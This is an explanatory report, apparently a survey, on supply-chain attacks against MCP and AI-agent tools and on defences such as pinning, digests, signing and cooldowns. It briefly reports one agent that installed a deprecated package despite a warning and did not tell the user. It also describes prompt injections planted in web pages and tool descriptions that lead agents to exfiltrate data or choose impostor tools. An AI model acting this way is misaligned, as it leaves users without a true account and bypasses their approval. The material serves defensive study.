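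*MCPGuard* (2025) concludes that the point of attack has moved from running code to interpreting text. It contrasts this with older software, which people can check with signatures, digests and isolated test runs. The contrast is partly overstated, since a digest can detect a changed sentence as easily as a changed program, if the client keeps one. It is harder to judge whether the new sentence is malicious. Malware scanners look for suspicious code, and disguising code can itself arouse suspicion. About half of the packages that Ohm and colleagues studied contained disguised code, as did flatmap-stream. But a sentence requesting a copy of every invoice needs no disguise, because some firms would want one.

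So far this difference matters more in principle than in practice, since no confirmed attack has relied on a changed definition alone.

#### Remote tools leave no copy to examine

In each of the older attacks, someone the attacker didn't control had a copy of the altered code. Freund examined the xz library on his own machine, users compared the store's version of The Great Suspender with the public source, and FireEye analysed a signed Orion file. A remote tool's code, however, may exist only on the provider's servers.

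This problem is older than agents, because anyone who uses a web service depends on code that the provider can change at will. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) cites a study of more than 90,000 skills for Amazon's Alexa assistant, which found that developers could change the service behind a skill after Amazon had approved it. The buyer of The Great Suspender could likewise change its separately hosted script. Agents make the problem more serious because they can act on what the service returns, using the user's files and accounts, before anyone has read it.

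#### New code at every launch

A developer who had already installed an older version of event-stream kept it until the next installation or update. An MCP client whose start command names no version may download the newest release the next time the server starts, which could be the next morning for an editor in daily use. In this respect a local server is more like a browser extension than a traditional library. Frequent fetching isn't new either, since Chrome's automatic updates spread The Great Suspender's tracking script in much the same way. It is also easier to fix than a remote tool's lack of a version, because the user can usually add a version number to the start command.

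#### The agent can choose

Package managers already make choices for developers. Ladisa and colleagues note that they fetch dozens or hundreds of dependencies that the developer never picked individually. But a package manager follows fixed rules, whereas an agent chooses tools by reading their descriptions, so a well-worded description can influence the choice.

*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* describes a malicious tool whose name or description makes it seem more relevant than a legitimate one, so the agent sends it work meant for the legitimate tool. This could also happen after approval. A user might approve two mail tools, one for sending invoices and one for newsletters. If the newsletter tool's description later changes to say that it handles invoices better, the agent may start using it for invoices without asking the user.

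An agent that can run commands may also install new software. Forever Security reported an attempted attack on Codex that shows attackers can target the decision to install. This evidence is limited, since it comes from one security company and concerns one agent.

#### One tool can steer another

Harm has spread from one piece of software to another before. In 2020 the health insurer Blue Shield of California found unauthorised code on its website. The code came from a browser extension on the computer of an employee who had edited the site (KrebsOnSecurity, 2020). The extension could insert the code because browsers let many extensions read and change the pages a user works on. The usual remedy is to separate programs and give each one less access.

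Separation works less well with agents, because the model passes information between the tools. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) tests ten combinations of tools, nine of which use tools from different servers. In each, one tool reads a web page or similar content that contains planted instructions. These direct the agent to collect private data with a second tool and send it out with a third. Each tool does only what it was designed to do. A change to a remote calculator could therefore expose files that only the agent's other tools can reach. This difference has the weakest precedent of those between agent tools and older software.

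MCP hardly differs from older software in having users who install code without reviewing it. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* correctly says that non-technical users install MCP servers this way, and it calls rug pulls especially dangerous for MCP for that reason. But few of The Great Suspender's users can have read its code, and Ladisa and colleagues consider a rigorous review of all dependencies impractical even for professional developers.

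### Do ordinary defences matter most?

Gaire and colleagues quote the writer Elena Cross, who calls attacks on agent tools "the supply chain problem all over again", only now inside language models. The four known attacks on approved agent software support her view, since all arrived as new releases of a package or extension. But nobody seems to have counted what share of all attacks on agent tools are ordinary package attacks, so any claim about "most" of them rests on a few cases.

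Microsoft found a later variant of Shai-Hulud in more than 400 npm packages. Like the original, it ran at installation, stole credentials and published itself under the victims' names. It could also add files to the settings of Claude and VS Code in the victims' code repositories, so that later use of either program could start it again. The agent gave the worm another way to persist, but the worm got in through an ordinary package. A company that had protected itself against npm worms would have avoided the infection without any measures specific to agents.

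Registries have also improved their defences since the first Shai-Hulud attack. GitHub removed the infected packages, and *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) announced stricter publishing rules. In 2026, according to GitHub, npm introduced an optional second approval before a new version becomes public. It also began to freeze publishing for 72 hours when the owner of an important account changes its email address. Version 12 of npm's command-line program turns off installation scripts by default.

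These measures would have helped in only some of the older cases. Turning off installation scripts would have blocked the first Shai-Hulud worm, and 56% of the packages in Ohm and colleagues' collection started their malicious code at installation. Turning off the scripts would not have stopped the event-stream attack, because npm's analysis describes code that acted when Copay's developers built their app, although the CERT Coordination Center lists the attack among abuses of installation scripts.

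The measure is also less useful for MCP servers than for most packages. The client runs a local server's code every time it starts the server, so an attacker can wait for the next launch. The malicious line in postmark-mcp, for example, didn't need an installation script.

Requiring a second approval before publication makes a stolen token less useful, which would probably have helped Cline. It gives no protection if the approver is the attacker, as with event-stream, xz and postmark-mcp.

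For local servers, the sceptics are right about priorities. Attackers have repeatedly used package releases and stolen credentials, and a firm that doesn't guard against these attacks gains little by scanning tool descriptions for hidden instructions. But attacks through remote servers are harder to detect, and a firm can do much less to stop them by pinning code or blocking installation scripts. It never installs a remote tool's code, so it has to rely on the provider to take those measures.

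## What does pinning guarantee?

Pinning means recording an exact version or digest at approval and refusing anything that differs. It can guarantee that the pinned part of a tool stays the same, but not that this part was safe when approved. People use the word for four measures that cover different layers of a tool.

### Four kinds of pinning

The simplest pin is a version number in the start command. Archestra's *Pin your MCP server versions* shows that this takes only a few extra characters, such as "@1.2.3" after the name of an npm package. When the publisher releases version 1.2.4, the client keeps running 1.2.3 until somebody edits the number. But this works only if the registry never puts new contents under an old version label. Publishers of Docker images, which bundle a program with the software it needs, can later move a label to a different image.

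The package manager computes a package's digest from the downloaded file, so if the contents change under the same version number, the digest no longer matches the pinned one. The digest of an ordinary npm or Python package covers the package's own code, while a Docker image's digest also covers the dependencies inside the image.

A lock file records the exact version of every dependency, including the dependencies of dependencies. Some formats also record digests, as Semgrep's *The best free, open-source supply-chain security tool?* explains. A digest of the tool definition covers only the text that the model reads.

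| Kind of pin | Layers it covers | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Version number | Package code, if the registry never replaces a published version | Dependencies |
| Package digest | Package code; for a Docker image, also the dependencies inside it | Dependencies outside the package |
| Full lock file with digests | Dependencies, and the package code if the same file or a separate pin fixes it | Anything the server downloads while running |
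| Digest of the tool definition | Definition | All code |

The three code pins also keep the tool's definition from changing if it ships inside the package, but not if the server downloads it at startup. None of the four pins covers a remote service, the data a tool returns, or the local configuration. A version pin is usually part of that configuration, so anyone who can edit the file can remove the pin, unless the client asks for approval again after every edit, as Cursor has done since it fixed MCPoison.

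### Pinning a definition, step by step

A client could pin the definition of send_invoice, the invoice mailer's tool, as follows.

1. Take the whole definition and put its fields in a standard order. Servers send definitions in a format called JSON, which allows the same fields in any order and with any spacing, so two equivalent copies can differ in their bytes. A standard called JCS sorts the fields by name and removes the optional spaces.
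2. Compute the digest with SHA-256, a function that turns text of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters.
3. Store the digest when a person approves the tool.
4. Each time the server sends its tool list, repeat the first two steps and compare the result with the stored digest.
5. If the two differ, withhold the tool from the model until somebody has read and approved the new definition.

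If the publisher adds the sentence about the "audit" address, the digest no longer matches and the model never receives the sentence. But the firm can't send invoices through the tool until someone deals with the change. If the publisher instead adds the blind copy to the code without changing the definition, the digest still matches and the client lets the call through.

The digest has to cover every field. If it covered only the main description, an attacker could put an instruction in an input's description, or keep a read-only label on a tool that now deletes files and has a new description saying so.

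It also matters when the digest is recorded. Software could store a digest the first time it connects to a tool, but a client that first connects after an attack would then record the poisoned definition as the trusted one. *ADR-004* (2026), a document from MCP Hangar, a program that controls an organisation's use of MCP servers, rejects this option and requires an administrator's approval instead. Each organisation can decide whether a mismatch leads to a log entry, a warning or a block, but only a block keeps the new text from the model.

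Definition pinning is the only one of the four kinds that a user can apply to a remote server. It would work even against a brief change aimed at a few users, because each client checks the copy it receives. But it also blocks many harmless updates. The phone-automation server that added the same two inputs to 37 tools would have caused 37 mismatches at once.

*PLAN — P56b Tool Definition Digest Binding (Q2 2026)* (2026) describes a design for recording which tool definition a reviewer saw. The digest only identifies the definition's text, and the plan explicitly disclaims any finding that the tool is safe or trusted.

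### SEP-1766, the proposal for digests in MCP

A proposal called SEP-1766 would require MCP servers to publish a SHA-256 digest for every tool. According to MCP Hangar, it was still open on May 1, 2026, and the maintainers hadn't merged it into the specification. On November 26 it wasn't among the accepted or final proposals in the Model Context Protocol's index.

A proposal that has no sponsor after 180 days becomes dormant under Model Context Protocol's *sep guidelines*, so dormancy doesn't mean anyone rejected it. Its supporters can revive it by finding a sponsor.

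To protect users from a malicious publisher, a client needs its own record of what the user approved, because the publisher could alter the definition and publish a new digest to match. The client can compute a digest for this record from the definition it receives, so client developers don't have to wait for SEP-1766. A shared format would mainly help reviewers, registries and clients check that they have the same definition.

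### One fixed release, 15 sets of dependencies

Pinning a server's version number can leave most of its code free to change. In November 2026, Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* reported that James Lagermann of Corelight, a network security company, had found this in the company's lab. One MCP server's configuration named an exact release and nobody edited it for five weeks, yet the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies in that time. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library, a library for login tokens and MCP's software development kit.

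The clients started their servers with uvx, which downloads and runs Python packages. They started one server 162 times in a week. Most starts reused an environment uvx had already built, but its cache held 19 builds of the same release, about one every two days. At each rebuild, uvx resolved the dependencies again from PyPI.

The project had a lock file with digests, but the launcher skipped it. A lock file belongs to the project a developer is building, and package managers generally don't apply the lock files of that project's dependencies. Someone who downloads the server's source code and installs it from the lock file gets the recorded versions. But uvx installs the server as a package and uses its dependency declarations, which often allow a range of versions. npm's usual lock file has the same limit. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) explains that it works for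 an application at the top of the dependency tree, but a package can't pass its lock file on to its users.

Help Net Security mentions no harmful code in the new versions. But the servers on this workstation connected to 11 management systems, including the firewall, over 1,600 times in one week, and a malicious dependency would have had the same access. In June 2026, a variant of the Shai-Hulud worm affected MCP-themed packages on PyPI and targeted the keys of AI coding assistants. A launcher that rebuilds every two days could install such a release even if it were available for only a few hours.

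Corelight also reviewed 35 MCP servers from two vendors' catalogues and its lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation fetched dependencies from a public registry, in some cases at every launch and in others only when somebody installed the server or built its image. The sample isn't random. Lagermann says every administrator he has talked to used at least one server with this problem, but he doesn't say how many he talked to.

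Corelight then froze five servers by fixing each to an exact version of its source code, installing it once from a lock file with digests, turning off update checks and starting the installed copy directly, without uvx. Over the next two weeks, clients started them 457 times, and each server's list of installed packages still matched the one from installation day. The test shows that ordinary use doesn't require fresh downloads, although a list of packages wouldn't reveal a file that somebody had edited in place.

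### Why pinning by one project can backfire

If users don't receive the lock file, the invoice mailer's publisher might try to protect them by naming exact versions in the package's own list of dependencies. Hao He and colleagues tested this approach on 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 GitHub repositories. They reconstructed what npm would have installed at five dates over a year, then repeated the reconstruction with every direct dependency pinned.

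For each project, they counted the "floating" dependencies, the places in the dependency tree where npm could automatically accept a newer version, including a malicious one. Pinning direct dependencies reduced the average only from 432 to 428, because most floating dependencies are further down the tree, in lists that other people write. The median GitHub repository in the sample had 11 direct dependencies and 150 indirect ones, excluding those used only for development.

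In large projects, pinning made the problem worse. In the statistical model that He and colleagues fitted, pinning multiplies the number of floating dependencies by roughly

e^(−0.519 + 0.084 × ln n),

where n is the total number of dependencies. For a project with 100 dependencies, this means about 12% fewer floating ones. With 1,000, it means about 6% more. The effect changes direction at 498 dependencies, and 26% of the GitHub repositories were at least that large.

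The increase comes from the way npm resolves conflicts. Suppose the invoice mailer and its PDF library both use the same image library. If both accept any recent version, npm can install one copy for both. If the mailer requires exactly version 2.1.0 but the PDF library needs 2.3 or later, npm installs two copies. Each copy can have its own floating dependencies, so an attacker has more dependencies to target.

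As expected, pinning also raised the average number of dependencies with known vulnerabilities from 2.1 to 2.7, and the average number of outdated direct dependencies from 6.0 to 8.8. These figures assume that nobody updated the pins during the year, so a maintainer who updates them regularly would see smaller increases.

The paper's title is broader than its result. He and colleagues count every floating dependency as an equally likely target, but real attackers may prefer some over others. Most other package managers install only one version of each package, so the researchers expect pinning direct dependencies to help little there but not to make things worse. They recommend that application developers use a lock file to freeze the whole dependency tree. Corelight did this with its five servers.

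They also simulated a collective approach, in which the maintainers of 100 well-chosen npm packages pin their dependencies and review every update. This reduced the average reach of an attack by 30%. If npm let those maintainers pass their complete lock files on to users, the reduction would be 76%. Both figures are optimistic because the simulation assumes that the maintainers review updates instantly and recognise every malicious one.

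### Pins preserve old flaws

A frozen server also stops receiving security fixes. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, and some of them were security-sensitive. Lagermann checks the servers he maintains for known vulnerabilities every night and updates any affected ones the next morning, a routine few small firms could keep up.

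It can also be hard to learn that a pinned server has a flaw. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) notes that MCP servers have no vulnerability database of their own and that applications have no standard file for listing the servers they use. The most common file name, mcp.json, appears in only 30.7% of the repositories that keep the list in a file, so a scanner may not find the list.

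Sometimes there is no fix to install. In November 2026, Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* described a Glow Labs study of records from coding sessions in which agents had installed or suggested deprecated MCP servers. In 98% of these sessions, the agent appeared to have taken the package's name from the model's training data. In the rest, the user had asked for the old package. The study left out sessions without a deprecated server, so it doesn't show how often agents install or suggest one.

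Glow Labs found four high-severity flaws in reference servers that their maintainers had archived in May 2025. The worst, in a server that controls a web browser, lets an attacker use a prompt injection to run any command on the user's machine. The maintainers replied that they would not release a fix from that repository. Glow Labs saw no sign that anyone had exploited the flaws, but the deprecated packages it counted have been downloaded from npm more than 17.3 million times since July 2025.

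Removing the packages from npm isn't possible either, because npm allows removal only for packages with one owner, fewer than 300 weekly downloads and no other public packages that depend on them. The old GitHub server had six owners and 185,239 downloads in a week. A deprecation label doesn't prevent installation, and in one session an agent read the label, installed the package anyway and didn't tell the user.

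The newest version of an abandoned server still has the flaw, so removing the pin wouldn't fix it. A pin would still protect the user if somebody took over the package and published a malicious update. The user can get rid of the flaw only by replacing the server, so an approval record should show whether anyone still maintains the tool.

### Pins preserve malice present at approval

If a user had first approved postmark-mcp at version 1.0.16 and pinned it, the tool would have kept sending the blind copies, and the digest would have matched at every launch. Pinning also preserves a dormant trigger that the reviewer missed, or a malicious dependency recorded in a lock file during the few hours it was online. Pinning therefore makes the moment of approval more important.

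### Waiting a few days before updating

A user who pins a tool still has to decide when to accept a new version. One option is to set a minimum age, so that the package manager ignores any release less than, say, seven days old. William Woodruff named this practice "dependency cooldowns" in November 2025 (Willison, *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*). Woodruff examined ten supply-chain attacks and found that eight were stopped in less than a week, according to *package managers need to cool down* (2026).

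*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 attacks on npm and PyPI packages between 2018 and 2026. In each, the attacker used a maintainer's stolen credentials. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day delay before installing new releases would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day delay would have kept out 40. It is not known when the registry removed one of the releases.

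These figures apply to attacks that use stolen credentials, which maintainers tend to notice quickly because they didn't make the release themselves. They don't cover attackers who first become trusted maintainers. The event-stream code went undetected for two and a half months and the xz backdoor for about five weeks, so a seven-day delay wouldn't have stopped either attack. The sample also includes only attacks that somebody discovered and documented.

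npm, uv (the program that includes uvx) and several other package managers now offer delays, but the settings need care. Version 11 of pnpm, an alternative to npm, waits one day by default. Santos-Grueiro points out that this default is loose: if no suitable release is old enough, pnpm installs a newer one anyway. In recent versions the delay is strict only if the user sets it explicitly.

Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies, has let projects delay updates since July 2025. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found 135 early adopters among 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot. Of the projects that set a general delay, 64.3% chose seven days. One repository had misspelled the name of the setting, so its delay had no effect.

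A delay doesn't help against accidental flaws, as Datadog's *dependency cooldowns* notes, because a release with such a flaw can pass any waiting period. Delaying can also postpone the fix, so users need a way to make exceptions for urgent security updates.

*on dependency cooldowns* (2025) argues that delays before installing new releases are easy to set up but disputes that they are effective. Santos-Grueiro's later figures are evidence that they do work against attacks with stolen credentials. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* grants that delays give their users a modest benefit but objects that they work only because other people install new releases first and get hacked. If everybody waited seven days, there would be no early victims to raise the alarm.

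This objection is weaker when scanners, rather than users, find malicious releases. Security companies can scan a new release without falling victim to it, and Koi found postmark-mcp with a scanner. But a user noticed the event-stream attack, and Freund discovered the xz backdoor because it slowed down his machine. If everyone waited, scanners would still catch some attacks during the delay, but attacks that only users notice would be found later.

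The same essay proposes that registries hold every new release in a public queue before anyone can install it, as the Linux distribution Debian does for 2 to 10 days before a package enters its testing version. Scanners and volunteer testers could examine the release during that time, and a notice to its maintainers might alert them to a theft. A queue would also protect people who forget to set a delay or who install a package outside the project where they set it. A queue seems better than leaving each user to configure a delay, but until registries adopt one, a strict delay of several days is a simple precaution for local servers.

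### The exact guarantee

For a local package or a tool definition, a digest pin guarantees that the bytes the client uses are the same bytes that somebody approved. This depends on five assumptions:

- The stored digest comes from the copy that the reviewer examined.
- The pin covers every package in the dependency tree, or every field of the definition.
- The client checks the exact copy it is about to use, every time, and refuses it if the digest differs.
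- An attacker can't alter the stored digest or the client.
- Nobody can construct two different inputs with the same digest. Otherwise a malicious publisher could prepare a harmless version and a harmful one together, and submit the harmless one for approval.

A version number without a digest also relies on the registry never to change the contents of a published version.

A program can behave differently even when its bytes are identical. It can wait for a certain date, download further instructions while it runs, or contact a service that has changed. Some tools in Chen and colleagues' test changed their answers even though their server versions were pinned.

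A user can't pin the code of a remote service because the user never receives it. The provider could publish a digest of its code, but the user couldn't check that the service was running that code, and the provider could change the code and keep sending the old digest. The provider can pin its own dependencies to protect the service from a compromised package, but the user has to trust that it did so.

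## What does a signature guarantee?

A valid signature guarantees that someone with a particular key signed exactly these bytes. A pinned tool can't change until a person approves the new version, but a client that relies on signatures accepts any new version signed with the right key. This spares users from approving routine updates, but it also lets through a harmful update that the publisher has signed.

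Signing and checking a release takes four steps.

1. The publisher creates two linked keys, keeps the private key secret and gives out the public key.
2. For each release, the publisher computes a digest of the bytes and uses the private key to turn the digest into a signature.
3. The client obtains the release, the signature and, from a source it trusts, the public key.
4. The client computes the digest of what it received and uses the public key to check it against the signature. If a single byte has changed, the check fails.

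Suppose someone breaks into a download site and adds the blind copy to the invoice mailer. Without the publisher's private key, the attacker can't forge the publisher's signature on the altered package, but could remove the signature, sign with a different key, or offer an old release that has a known flaw and a genuine signature. The client therefore has to reject unsigned releases and check signatures against a key chosen in advance. To reject the old release, it also has to check which version is current.

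### Several keys and an expiry date

The Update Framework (TUF), a 2010 design for software updaters, gives clients a signed record of the current version. It divides signing among several roles with separate keys. The owners of the root keys normally keep them offline and use them to authorize the keys for the other roles. One role signs the digests of releases, another signs a list of current version numbers, and a third signs a short-lived statement of which list is newest. A role can require several signatures, such as three out of five, so that an attacker can't sign for it with one stolen key.

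The client records the version numbers it has seen and rejects older ones. An attacker might instead hide a security fix by answering every request with the same old files, which The Update Framework calls an indefinite freeze attack. The short-lived statement defends against this because it soon expires, and the client then detects that nothing newer has arrived. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* describes these "heartbeats" as the most controversial part of the design and the threat as narrow.

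The Update Framework's specification also covers the opposite attack. Someone who briefly controls the version list could raise the version numbers so high that every later genuine update looks like an older version.

### Short-lived keys and a public log

A private key that a publisher keeps for years may be stolen. Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, replaces the long-lived key with a new one that is valid only briefly. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) describes the process. The publisher logs in with an existing identity, such as a GitHub build job. A service called Fulcio issues a short-lived certificate that ties the new key to that identity. The publisher signs the release, and a public log called Rekor records the signature. Clients then check for the expected identity, so they don't have to keep a list of keys.

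Publishers can search the log for signatures in their name that they didn't make, though this helps only if somebody looks. The log doesn't show where a release was published. If a publisher uploads the same signed package to two registries, both copies have the same signature, so a client can't use it to tell which registry supplied the package.

### A signed account of the build

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) and in-toto cover how a package was made. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), SLSA provenance includes the identity of the build system, the build instructions and parameters, the environment variables and the digests of the dependencies. This provenance uses a format from in-toto, which can also cover a longer series of steps. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) explains that a client can use in-toto's signed records to check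 that the expected steps produced the file it received.

For the invoice mailer, a client could require proof that GitHub's build service made the package from the publisher's public repository. A package that an attacker built on a laptop and uploaded would fail this check, even if it came from the publisher's usual npm account.

### Which attacks get through?

The table assumes a client that requires each check and rejects any release that fails it. "Traceable" means that a signed record shows which identity or build system was involved.

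| Event | Simple signature | The Update Framework | Sigstore | SLSA or in-toto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief without the key alters a release | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| A thief without the key offers an old signed release | Passes | Stopped | Passes | Passes |
| A thief has the publishing token | Stopped if the signing key is separate | Stopped if a release needs another key | Stopped if the token doesn't open the signing identity; otherwise traceable | Stopped if the token only permits uploads; otherwise traceable |
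| An attacker hijacks the build system | Passes | Passes | Passes, but traceable | Passes, but traceable |
| The publisher turns malicious | Passes | Passes | Passes, but traceable | Passes, but traceable |

These measures differ most when a publishing token is stolen, as in the Cline attack. If a registry signs whatever a valid token uploads, it will sign the thief's release too. If the client requires a signature from the publisher's own key or build job, the thief also needs access to that key or build job. The tampered Claude Code extension would probably have failed such a check, since, according to Anthropic, its own systems were not compromised.

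A hijacked build system is harder to defend against, because the publisher signs the result in good faith, as SolarWinds did. Requiring several signatures doesn't help if all the signers approve the same altered file. SLSA's stricter levels keep the build system's signing key away from the steps that a project can edit. An attacker who changes only a build script then can't forge the provenance, the signed record of how the file was built, but one who controls the whole build system can still sign a false record.

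The best check is for someone else to build the same source code on a separate system and compare digests. The comparison only works if builds are reproducible, meaning the same source produces the same bytes every time. Requiring releases to come from the public source would also have made the xz attack harder to hide, since the script that activated the backdoor was only in the release archive.

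None of these measures stops a publisher who turns malicious. The developer of postmark-mcp could have signed version 1.0.16 with the same key as the earlier, clean versions. Sigstore's log would have recorded who signed the release, but Koi says the developer was already using his real name.

### ETDI: signed and versioned definitions

These systems sign files, so they don't cover a tool definition that a server writes while it runs. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes an Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, in which providers sign the definitions too. The signature covers a tool's name, description, input and output formats, version number and required permissions. Any change to these requires a new signed version.

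The client rejects a definition if the signature is invalid. Otherwise it compares the definition with the one on record:

- If the tool is new, the client asks the user to approve it.
- If the version number is higher, the client asks again.
- If the version number is the same but the digest has changed, the client logs tampering and asks again.
- If the version number is lower, the client logs a warning and follows a local policy, which could be to allow, warn or block.

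The paper's sample code doesn't include that policy. It warns about the older version and then stores it as approved, so if a developer copied the code unchanged, users could be moved back to a flawed version.

This design's protection against rug pulls comes mostly from the stored digest and the new approval, which a client can provide without signatures. The signature adds evidence of who wrote the new definition. Since every new version prompts the user, ETDI has the same problem with approval fatigue as pinning.

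ETDI doesn't fully deal with the paper's example of a rug pull. A wallpaper tool has permission to use the internet and change the desktop background. Weeks later, its provider changes the server code so that the tool also uploads financial documents, but leaves the version at 1.0. The signed definition is still valid, so the client doesn't ask for approval again. Bhatt and colleagues suggest adding a digest of the service's API contract, the formal description of the requests it accepts, but a service can start copying files without changing that description.

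Clients could come with the providers' public keys, or get them from a trusted key registry or through certificate authorities. In another version of the design, an identity provider (a company that handles logins for other services) issues a signed token for each version of a tool. Clients would then have to trust that company to identify tool providers correctly.

Bhatt and colleagues report no experiment, but they link to demonstration code. There is also a Python package, *Model Context Protocol Python SDK with ETDI Security*, which can check signatures and store approvals. Its files on PyPI have no provenance attestations. The package is called mcp-etdi, but the installation command on its page uses the name "mcp", which belongs to MCP's official Python package. No widely used client appears to have adopted ETDI.

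### MCPS: signatures on every message

*MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes signing the tool definitions and every message between client and server. Each message carries a random number and the time, and the receiver rejects any message that reuses a number or is more than a few minutes old. If an attacker records a signed request to pay an invoice and sends it again, the receiver rejects the copy.

The signature on a tool definition covers its name, description and input format, plus the author's web address if the author supplies one. Sharif describes this as the full tool object, but it leaves out the title, the output format and the annotations. A server could therefore label a tool that deletes files as read-only without invalidating the signature, and that label may lead a client to skip confirmation.

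The signature doesn't cover a version number or the date of signing either, so an old signed definition remains valid. MCPS partly addresses this by telling clients to store a digest when they first see a tool and compare it at each later connection. A client that has stored the current digest would notice an older definition, but one connecting for the first time would not. The digest covers the same fields as the signature, so it also misses changed annotations.

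To link keys to servers, MCPS uses "Agent Passports", certificates that tie a key to a web address. An organisation called a trust authority issues them. Anyone can run a trust authority, and each client has a list of those it accepts. There are five trust levels:

| Level | What MCPS requires |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; a passport that a server issues to itself always counts as level 0 |
| 1 | Signed messages and a passport from any trust authority |
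| 2 | A passport from an authority that the client trusts |
| 3 | Level 2, signed tool definitions, and a check by the authority that the holder controls the web address |
| 4 | Level 3, identity checks in both directions, a security audit, and a check that the authority hasn't withdrawn the passport |

When a tool's definition changes, clients should by default ask the user at levels 1 and 2 and reject the tool at levels 3 and 4. Sharif acknowledges that MCPS doesn't protect against a malicious publisher, a stolen key or a compromised trust authority. He also warns against treating a valid signature as evidence that a tool is safe.

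The draft reports no tests against attacks. It is an internet draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. Sharif issued a revision on August 21, 2026, which expires in February 2027. The latest stored copy of the IETF's page for the draft, from May, lists no responsible area director, so the draft was still far from becoming a standard then.

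The March draft also needs changes to fit the current protocol, because it has client and server agree to use MCPS during the opening handshake, which MCP removed in July. Sharif has published software packages for MCPS and proposed it as an early-stage project of the Open Source Security Foundation. No widely used client appears to have adopted MCPS or ETDI.

### Attested Tool-Server Admission

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a system that signs neither tool definitions nor code. The system grew out of an attempt to let an agent from the company Enclawed use Google's Gmail server without giving the agent every tool the server offers.

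A server publishes a short signed statement that gives its identity, publisher, version and clearance level, such as "internal" or "restricted". The statement can also list the web addresses at which it is valid. The client checks the signature against a list of public keys the operator has chosen. Each key is valid only for certain clearance levels, so a signer approved for "internal" can't clear a server for more sensitive data. In Enclawed's stricter edition, the list of keys can't be changed after the program starts.

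The operator also makes a list of allowed tools for each server, and the client blocks calls to any other tool. If the Gmail server later adds a tool that deletes every message, the agent can't use it. But the list contains only names, so the client still allows a tool whose description or code has changed if its name is the same. Metere acknowledges that the signed statement covers admission only and leaves later changes to separate monitoring software. The statement has no expiry date of its own, although the signer's key can have one.

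The software passed all 48 of its automated tests. Metere also had a small language model, Llama 3.2, generate disguised tool names and forged statements. The client rejected all 27,025 distinct names and all 14,378 forgeries. These rejections were almost certain in advance, because the client accepts only exact matches for names and the model had no private key. The other adversarial tests were more useful, because they exposed a weakness in how an earlier version tied a statement to a server's address. None of the reported tests includes a server that turns malicious after approval.

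A further test used Google's live Gmail server. The client forwarded a call to a tool on its allowed list and blocked a call to one that wasn't. Google doesn't publish a signed clearance statement, so Enclawed used its own signed extension instead. The test therefore shows that the allowed list works with a real server, but not whether a server's signed clearance statement does.

Enclawed uses the system in its own products. Metere says that public servers don't publish such statements because there is no standard for them. The paper is inconsistent about whether Metere has submitted the design to MCP's maintainers. Metere describes submission as the next step in one section but cites a numbered proposal in the acknowledgements.

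| | ETDI | MCPS | Attested Tool-Server Admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it signs | Whole tool definition | Messages and part of each definition | Statement about the server |
| Who decides which keys to trust | Client developer, key registry or identity provider | Each client, through its list of trust authorities | The operator |
| Response to a changed definition | New approval | New approval or rejection | None |
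| Evidence | Demonstration code | No attack tests in the draft | Automated tests and a live Gmail test |
| Known use | Developers' own package | Developer's own packages | Enclawed's products |

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) itself doesn't provide signed tool definitions. Its *Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs)* lists 36 accepted or final proposals, the newest from April 2026, and none adds signatures. Even if MCP had adopted all three designs, they would not have caught the harmful version of postmark-mcp, because its blind copy was in the package code, which none of the three signs.

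### A valid signature from the wrong provider

A valid signature shows that a tool's bytes were signed with a particular key, but not that a tool named send_invoice comes from the provider the user has in mind. An attacker can write a different tool with the same name and sign it with a new key. The signature would be valid, so the client also has to know which provider's key the user expects.

In *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026) tested how often agents choose the wrong provider's tool. They connected the agent to a legitimate server, which offered a tool that fetches and stores a dataset, and to an attacker's server. The attacker could change only its own tool. They gave that tool either the same name as the legitimate one or an unrelated name. Its description was unrelated, copied, or copied in substance with added claims such as "officially verified".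 Its inputs either suited the task or didn't.

These choices give twelve combinations. Anbiaee and colleagues tested each on five models, running ten wordings of the request five times each. The table covers five of the combinations and gives the share of the 50 runs in which the agent chose the attacker's tool.

| Attacker's tool | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.7 Max | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 5 |
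|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same name, unrelated description, unsuitable inputs | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Same name, copied description, unsuitable inputs | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Same name, copied description, suitable inputs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 84% | 6% |
| Same name, claims of approval, suitable inputs | 96% | 100% | 100% | 70% | 26% |
| Unrelated name, claims of approval, suitable inputs | 4% | 20% | 50% | 42% | 0% |

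A matching name was neither sufficient nor necessary. With a copied name and description, the attack never worked if the inputs were unsuitable, but with suitable inputs it worked every time on three models. Some models chose the attacker's tool even under an unrelated name. (Another table in the paper gives Gemini's rate for the copied tool as 88% instead of 84%.)

In 94% of runs with the copied tool and 74% of runs with the same name and claims of approval, Claude Sonnet 5 asked the user which tool to use. Asking is safer than choosing silently, but the user then needs a way to tell the two providers apart.

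Half of the requests stressed the trusted destination or the intended provider, but three models still chose the copied tool in every run. A model picking at random between two nearly identical tools would choose the attacker's about half the time, so something other than chance probably influenced the choice. It may have been the order in which the client listed the tools, which the researchers didn't vary.

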